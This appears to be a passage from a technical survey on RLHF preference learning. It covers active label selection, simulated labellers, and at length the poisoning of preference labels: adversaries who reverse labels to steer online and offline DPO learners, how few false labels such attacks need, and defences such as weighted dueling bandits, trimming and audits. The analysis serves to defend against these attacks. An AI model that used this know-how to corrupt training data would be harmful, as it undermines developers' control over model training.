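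*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), an early test of actively choosing comparisons, trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The learner repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and trained on the one its selection rule ranked most informative. None of the three rules tested, including Thompson sampling and a variance rule, significantly outperformed random choice over five runs. According to the paper, this setup may underestimate the benefit of active selection.

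*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes such failures to poor uncertainty estimates. Its method, BAL-PM, also favours a varied set of comparisons. It needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries. These savings are for a model that predicts preferences, not for a language model trained using that model.

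In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most direct negative result on active selection in online training. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, using 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Three reward models and several versions of GPT-5 provided the labels. With the same number of labels, active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

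Oh and colleagues build their selection method on *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), which repeatedly generates a large batch of answer pairs and labels those that rank highest under a selection rule. They first choose the prompts on which the model's answers are most unpredictable, and then, among the pairs for those prompts, label the ones with the largest predicted reward difference. ADPO would generally use its own prediction for such pairs instead of asking for a label. If the predictions are right, these pairs are also the least informative about reward differences. We therefore cannot infer from the negative result how an ensemble or a matrix of past comparisons would have performed.

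Active selection did help when training was unstable. On the harmlessness task, with labels from the Beaver reward model, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average benchmark accuracy by 9.55 points (standard deviation 15.90 across runs), while active selection raised it by 0.06 points (standard deviation 0.36). Oh et al. attribute the difference to occasional collapses under random selection. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

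These results conflict less once we separate what each experiment changed.

| Experiment | What differed from the baseline | Labels needed for similar performance |
|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Online training and choice of pairs | Under 20,000 instead of 200,000 |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Choice of pairs | About 3,000 instead of 30,000 |
| BAL-PM | Choice of pairs | 33% and 68% fewer |
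| ADPO | Skipped labels and added pseudo-labels | 32,000 instead of 62,000, with early stopping almost as good |
| DEPO | Bonus in the training loss | Perhaps 10% to 16% fewer |
| Oh and colleagues | Choice of prompts and pairs | No consistent saving |

The large savings in labels from choosing which pairs to label come from learners with a separate preference model and an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. Methods based on DPO have saved far fewer labels or none. The 2022 result suggests that an uncertainty estimate alone may not be enough.

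### Simulated labellers and uncounted labels

The simulated labellers in both DeepMind experiments follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and so do the reward models trained on their labels. Real people may get tired, guess or apply changing standards. They may also take longer to judge informative pairs. For one reading-comprehension prompt in Asghari and colleagues' test, the least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences, while the most informative pair contained longer answers with different explanations. A tenfold reduction in labels could therefore save less than 90% of the labelling time.

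Win rates can also rise without real improvement when the same model labels the training data and judges the result. Some policies trained by Oh and colleagues had win rates above 90% when judged by a weak reward model, although their benchmark accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points. Both DeepMind experiments measured performance only with the simulator that had supplied the labels.

None of these experiments measures regret, because they evaluate only the trained models. In the 2026 DeepMind experiment, the learner sampled each token from the five most probable ones when collecting comparisons, but always chose the most probable token during evaluation. The results are therefore closer to measurements of sample complexity.

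The label counts also leave out comparisons used for tuning. Asghari and colleagues' offline learner saved its policy every 160 batches and kept the saved policy with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. With 200,000 training labels, it had about 20 policies to compare. If people made one comparison per prompt for each policy, choosing among them would take about 20,000 labels, as many as the exploring learner needed for all its training.

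DEPO has a similar problem. Its win rate on prompts like those in training was 74.1% at the chosen bonus strength but fell to 72.4%, slightly below iterative DPO's, when the bonus was doubled. The model writes different answers at each strength, and these need their own labels, so trying four strengths, as the paper did, takes about four times as many labels as a single run. This far outweighs the estimated saving of 10% to 16%.

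## Falsified labels: robust dueling bandits and the cost of an attack

Every guarantee so far assumes that no one falsifies the labels. A crowdworker who wants to sabotage a model could do so, as could anyone able to alter labels before they reach the training system. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies an adversary who sees which two answers the learner chose and which one the person preferred, and then decides whether to reverse the label. The adversary can reverse at most C labels in T rounds, where C is called the corruption budget. The learner cannot tell which labels are false.

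Even honest annotators often prefer the worse answer, but their errors are random and average out. An adversary can concentrate false labels on the comparisons where they do the most harm.

### Less weight for uncertain pairs

A false label does the most harm where the learner has little other evidence. If the learner has compared two answers 1,000 times, one reversed label changes the share of wins by 0.1 percentage points. But if it has never compared similar answers, the false label is its only evidence.

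Di and colleagues assume linear rewards and measure this lack of evidence by the uncertainty u(z), which APPO uses to decide when to ask. Their algorithm, RCDB (robust contextual dueling bandit), labels every pair and gives each label the weight

w = min(1, α/u(z))

in both the maximum-likelihood fit and the matrix V. Labels on familiar pairs count in full, while labels on unfamiliar pairs count for less. The weight comes from He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, whose learner observes rewards directly.

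Without weights, C false labels can shift the estimate enough that the confidence radius must grow from order √d to order √d + C. He and colleagues explain that this produces a regret term of order C√T. With weights, each false label can add at most α to the radius. Setting α = √d/C limits their total contribution to √d, so the radius stays of order √d.

The smaller weights slow down learning, but only to a limited extent. By the same determinant argument that limits APPO's labels, the sum of w · u² over all rounds is at most of order d log T. In rounds with a reduced weight, w · u² equals αu, so the uncertainties in those rounds add up to at most order d/α = √d · C. Multiplying by the radius gives regret of order dC. Rounds with full weight add the usual d√T. With κ restored, regret over both answers is

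Õ(κd√T + κdC).

(Di and colleagues write κ for the smallest slope, which is 1/κ here.)

Suppose there is a single direction, V starts at 1, every feature difference equals 1, and C = 20, so that α = 0.05. If the adversary reverses the first 20 labels, together they count as much as about 1.2 unweighted labels. But the weights also slow learning, so the learner needs about 760 labels to bring its uncertainty down to 0.05, compared with 399 without weights.

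False labels at most double the regret bound as long as their number, C, is no more than √T. In a million rounds, that is 1,000 false labels, or 0.1% of the total. With d = 10 and rewards that differ by at most 2, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret once about 4% of labels are false, even ignoring constants and logarithms, so it guarantees nothing beyond that point.

### Why the cost grows with dC

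Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order κ(d√T + dC) for every preference curve. The κdC term arises even in a simple problem where one of d unrelated answers is better than the rest by 1 and wins with probability 1/2 + 1/κ. An adversary can make that answer's results look like coin flips by reversing a label in only one of every κ comparisons, so C false labels can hide the answer for about κC comparisons. To be sure of finding it, a learner has to try each of the d answers about κC times, and nearly all of these trials lose reward.

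The lower bound uses a preference curve with slope 1/κ everywhere, whereas the logistic curve is steep for evenly matched answers. For the logistic curve, Di and colleagues give a second algorithm, RCDB-S, which estimates the slope at each pair. This removes κ from the √T term but not from the term for false labels, because the adversary can wait for lopsided comparisons, where each false label shifts the estimate more. If two answers differ in reward by 5, the better one wins about 993 of 1,000 comparisons, and reversing seven of those wins lowers the estimated difference to about 4.3. Reversing seven labels on an evenly matched pair changes the estimate by only 0.03.

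Earlier work considered a weaker adversary, who must decide which comparisons to corrupt before the learner picks a pair. For that adversary, Saha and Gaillard (2022) proved a regret bound for a fixed set of answers and no prompts. Corruption adds a term of order C to the bound, with no factor for the number of answers.

### When the learner does not know C

RCDB needs C, the number of false labels, to set α. If C is unknown, the learner has to assume an upper limit C̄. As long as C stays below C̄, regret is of order κd(√T + C̄). If C exceeds C̄, the theorem's bound on regret grows in proportion to T.

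Setting C̄ = √T protects a learner against up to √T false labels without changing the order of its regret. For observed rewards, He et al. prove that any algorithm with near-optimal regret on honest data can suffer regret proportional to T once C reaches about √T. A learner that accepts higher regret on honest data may be able to withstand more false labels. With C̄ = T^(3/4), RCDB tolerates 31,600 false labels in a million rounds instead of 1,000, but its regret bound is about 16 times as high even if every label is honest.

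### Trajectories and rare bad outcomes

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply the same weights to tasks with many steps. Their learner compares each new trajectory once with a fixed reference trajectory. It maximises the average reward of the worst share v of trajectories instead of the average over all of them, which suits tasks where rare failures matter most. When the learner knows the transition probabilities, regret is of order

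κd√(T/v) + κdC/v.

At v = 1 the objective is ordinary expected reward, and the bound has the same form as RCDB's. At v = 0.2, the term for false labels is five times as large, because an error confined to the worst fifth of trajectories changes their average five times as much as it changes the overall average. Learning the transitions adds a separate term that does not depend on C.

Ni and Lai tested the weights in a small task with nine choices at the first step, 6,000 rounds, 20 false labels and v = 0.2. With known transitions, the weighted learner's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack. A learner with equal weights and a wider confidence radius had regret between 5,367 and 5,505. A learner that did not allow for false labels sometimes had lower regret than either, because its narrower confidence set made it explore less. But with 80 false labels, the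 true reward fell outside that learner's confidence set in all ten runs, so its guarantee failed.

### How few false labels can steer a learner

An attacker may want the learner to settle on a particular option rather than simply do badly. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies this for learners that observe rewards. If the learner's regret over T rounds is of order log T, an attacker can make it choose a given option in nearly every round by changing rewards by a total of order log T. Extending a run from a million rounds to a billion raises log T by only half. The total change needed is small because a low-regret learner soon stops trying options that look poor, so it gathers little evidence that could correct its mistake.

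A short argument extends this result to comparisons. Suppose two answers differ in reward by a small Δ, and a learner has total regret G over both answers. On honest data, it compares the two at most about G/Δ times. If the second answer is better, an adversary can make the labels look as they would if the first were better by changing each label with probability about Δ/2. This takes about G/2 false labels on average, regardless of Δ. The learner then behaves as if the first answer were better and loses at least Δ in nearly every round. If its regret on honest data is 1,000, about 500 false labels are enough.

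This argument also explains why attacks that need few false labels are compatible with RCDB's guarantee. To withstand C false labels, a learner must incur regret of at least about 2C on honest data, because it has to keep testing answers that already look worse. A learner protected against √T false labels therefore cannot also have regret of order log T on easy problems. A learner with regret of order √T can be misled by order √T false labels, which is consistent with the limit that He and colleagues proved.

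Two conditions limit where the argument applies. First, the false labels must be consistent with some reward function the learner considers possible. For example, if reward is linear in one feature and three answers have feature values −1, 0 and 1, no linear reward makes the middle answer the unique best.

Second, regret must count both answers. XPO draws its second answer from the reference policy in every round, however low the regret on its first answer is. If the reference policy gives the truly better answer 10% of the time, the learner keeps receiving honest comparisons with that answer, and the attacker has to keep falsifying some of them, so the attacker's budget grows in proportion to T. Weak second answers make labels less informative, but if they are varied and the learner keeps having them labelled, the attacker also has to falsify more labels.

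### Attacking and defending P2R

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, study an attack on P2R, the interface that turns comparisons with a fixed reference trajectory into numerical rewards. They prove that an attacker can steer the learner towards a chosen policy, and that the number of false labels needed is at most about the number of labels P2R requests. That number is of order κ²d²/g², where g is the reward error that the underlying algorithm tolerates. For a fixed g, the number of false labels needed therefore stays bounded however many trajectories the learner runs. The result requires that the target policy could have produced the reference trajectory, or that this trajectory has zero reward.

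Their defence, R-P2R, assumes a different limit, with at most C false labels on each trajectory rather than in total. It repeats each comparison more often if C is large and adjusts the observed share of wins upwards to allow for reversed labels. The total number of labels is of order

max(κ²d²/g², κCd^(3/2)/g),

so it does not increase until C passes a certain size.

R-P2R tolerates only a tiny share of false labels. The theorem's constants limit it to g/(64κ√d), which is about one in 15,000 for d = 20, g = 0.1 and rewards that differ by at most 1. In the paper's simulation, a learner moving around a grid took the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same as P2R without an attack. This confirms that the defence works within the theorem's limit, but the test was not demanding, because the stated settings imply about eight trillion comparisons for each labelled state and action,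 of which the attacker reversed about five million, or one in 1.6 million.

### Attacks on a fixed dataset

An attacker who targets offline training faces a different problem, because the dataset already contains the honest comparisons. Nika and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026).

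The 2026 paper studies reversed labels in DPO for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features up to normalisation. Reversing one label shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by a fixed amount, at most 2β. To make a target policy the optimum, the attacker must cancel the gradient g† that the unaltered data produce at that policy, which takes at least ‖g†‖/(2β) reversed labels. This gradient is a sum over all pairs, so it normally grows with the dataset, and the bound grows with it. If the gradient's norm averages 0.1β per pair, the attacker must reverse at least 5% of the labels.

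Yang and colleagues suggest that a smaller β can make attacks harder because each reversed label has less effect. But β also scales the gradients of pairs with unaltered labels by the same factor, so this advantage largely cancels unless the loss includes a strong extra penalty on the weights.

The bound is higher if the labels affect different parts of the policy. Suppose g† is 100 times as large as the effect of one reversed label. If all the effects point the same way, 100 reversed labels could be enough, but if they are at right angles to each other, the attacker needs at least 10,000. These limits apply to reaching one specific policy, but an attacker who only wants to make the model worse may need fewer.

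Some offline defences tolerate large numbers of false labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) allows an adversary to corrupt a fixed fraction of all pairs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, 2024) gives a method that, under certain regularity conditions, recovers the true reward as the dataset grows, if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. By contrast, an online learner with near-optimal regret can fail completely at about √T false labels, because its choices determine how much uncorrupted evidence it collects.

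*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes the newest offline defence, Trim-K, which removes the K pairs whose reversal could change the DPO gradient most. It also proposes a softer version that gives these pairs less weight. Like RCDB, both versions limit the influence of labels without trying to detect the false ones. But they rank pairs only by the length of the feature difference, regardless of how many other pairs provide evidence in the same direction.

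For any K false labels, the paper bounds how far Trim-K's gradient can be from that of ordinary DPO on honest data. The explicit form of this bound is never smaller than the corresponding bound for ordinary DPO with no defence, because it also includes the error from discarding honest pairs. The theorem therefore does not show that trimming helps. In the experiments, trimming helped most when the false labels were concentrated on the pairs it removed. The developer has to supply an upper limit on K, and if there are no false labels, a limit above zero makes the result less accurate.

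### Fewer labels make each false one more harmful

Neither RCDB's theorem nor the P2R analysis bounds the regret of a learner that both skips labels and faces up to C false ones in total. Together, though, their results imply a trade-off between requesting fewer labels and resisting false ones. An adversary who falsifies every label controls the learner completely, because the learner has no other evidence about the reward. If the learner requests T^(2a) labels, this takes T^(2a) false ones, but far fewer can do serious damage.

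Suppose a learner compares two answers whose rewards differ by a small Δ, and does so n times in T rounds. The adversary can make the answers look equally good by reversing about Δ/4 of the labels, so C false labels can hide a difference of about 4C/n. The learner then has to guess, and loses about 2CT/n on average over the run. Each false label adds regret on the order of T/n because each label guides the choice in T/n rounds. With n = T^(2a), the false labels add about C · T^(1−2a) to the usual regret of T^(1−a). At a = 1/2, this gives √T + C, the same form as Di and colleagues' bound for a fixed number of features.

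The table gives these quantities for a million rounds, ignoring constants. The last column shows how many false labels it takes to add as much regret as the ordinary regret.

| a | Labels | Loss per false label | False labels that match the ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 63,100 | 16 | 251 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A threshold rule can also make an early mistake permanent. In APPO, a label reduces uncertainty whether it is true or false. In the one-direction example with a threshold of 0.1, the learner stops asking for labels after 99. If the reward difference is 0.5, the better answer should win about 62 of these comparisons, and 13 false labels are enough to give the other answer a majority. The learner then shows the worse answer for the rest of the run and loses about 500,000 in total reward over a million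 rounds. AURORA and P2R have the same weakness because they never restore a reward function they have eliminated. If false labels eliminate the true function, the learner stops asking once the remaining functions agree.

RCDB's weights could protect a threshold rule, at a cost in labels. Suppose APPO uses these weights and labels the pair it tests, which also fixes the gap in its original label count. Its counting argument then gives, up to constants, logarithms and κ,

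regret of order d²/Δ + dC, with order d²/Δ² + dC/Δ labels.

Neither bound grows with T, but the learner must be given both Δ and C. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the first part of the label bound is 10,000, and each false label the learner is set to tolerate adds 100. This result is calculated from the two existing proofs and is not a published theorem.

### Repeating and auditing labels

Asking three people about each pair and taking the majority triples the number of labels. When honest labellers agree, an adversary needs two false labels to reverse a majority, so an adversary limited to C false labels in total can reverse about C/2 pairs. But the damage depends mainly on the share of labels that are false, and spending the same money on new comparisons of similar answers reduces that share just as much. Repeats are more useful when a fixed proportion of labellers are dishonest and the better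 answer is obvious. If 10% of labellers are dishonest, a majority of three is then wrong 2.8% of the time. When the answers are close in quality, honest people often disagree too, and a majority of three is much less reliable.

A learner could also keep requesting labels in a random 1% of the rounds it would otherwise skip. For the pair with a reward difference of 0.5, this adds about 10,000 labels over a million rounds and raises the number of false labels needed to mislead the learner from 13 to about 1,200. If each label costs 1, the extra labels cost far less than the 500,000 in reward that the learner could lose.

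A developer can also have a trusted person relabel a sample of pairs, but honest disagreement makes false labels hard to detect. In the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, two simulated labels on the same pair agreed only 62% of the time. If 1% of the original labels on such pairs were false, disagreement would rise from 38% to 38.24%. The developer would have to relabel about 160,000 pairs for this increase to reach twice its standard error, even if they knew the honest rate exactly. On pairs with a reward difference of 5, about 550 would be enough because honest labels almost always agree, but an adversary who expects the audit can avoid falsifying labels on those pairs.

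The developer could instead check the learner's decision. For the pair that 13 false labels reversed, about 68 trusted labels would put the estimated reward difference two standard errors above zero. That is more than two thirds of the 99 labels the learner used to choose, so checking every close decision takes nearly as many trusted labels as having trusted people label the pairs from the start.
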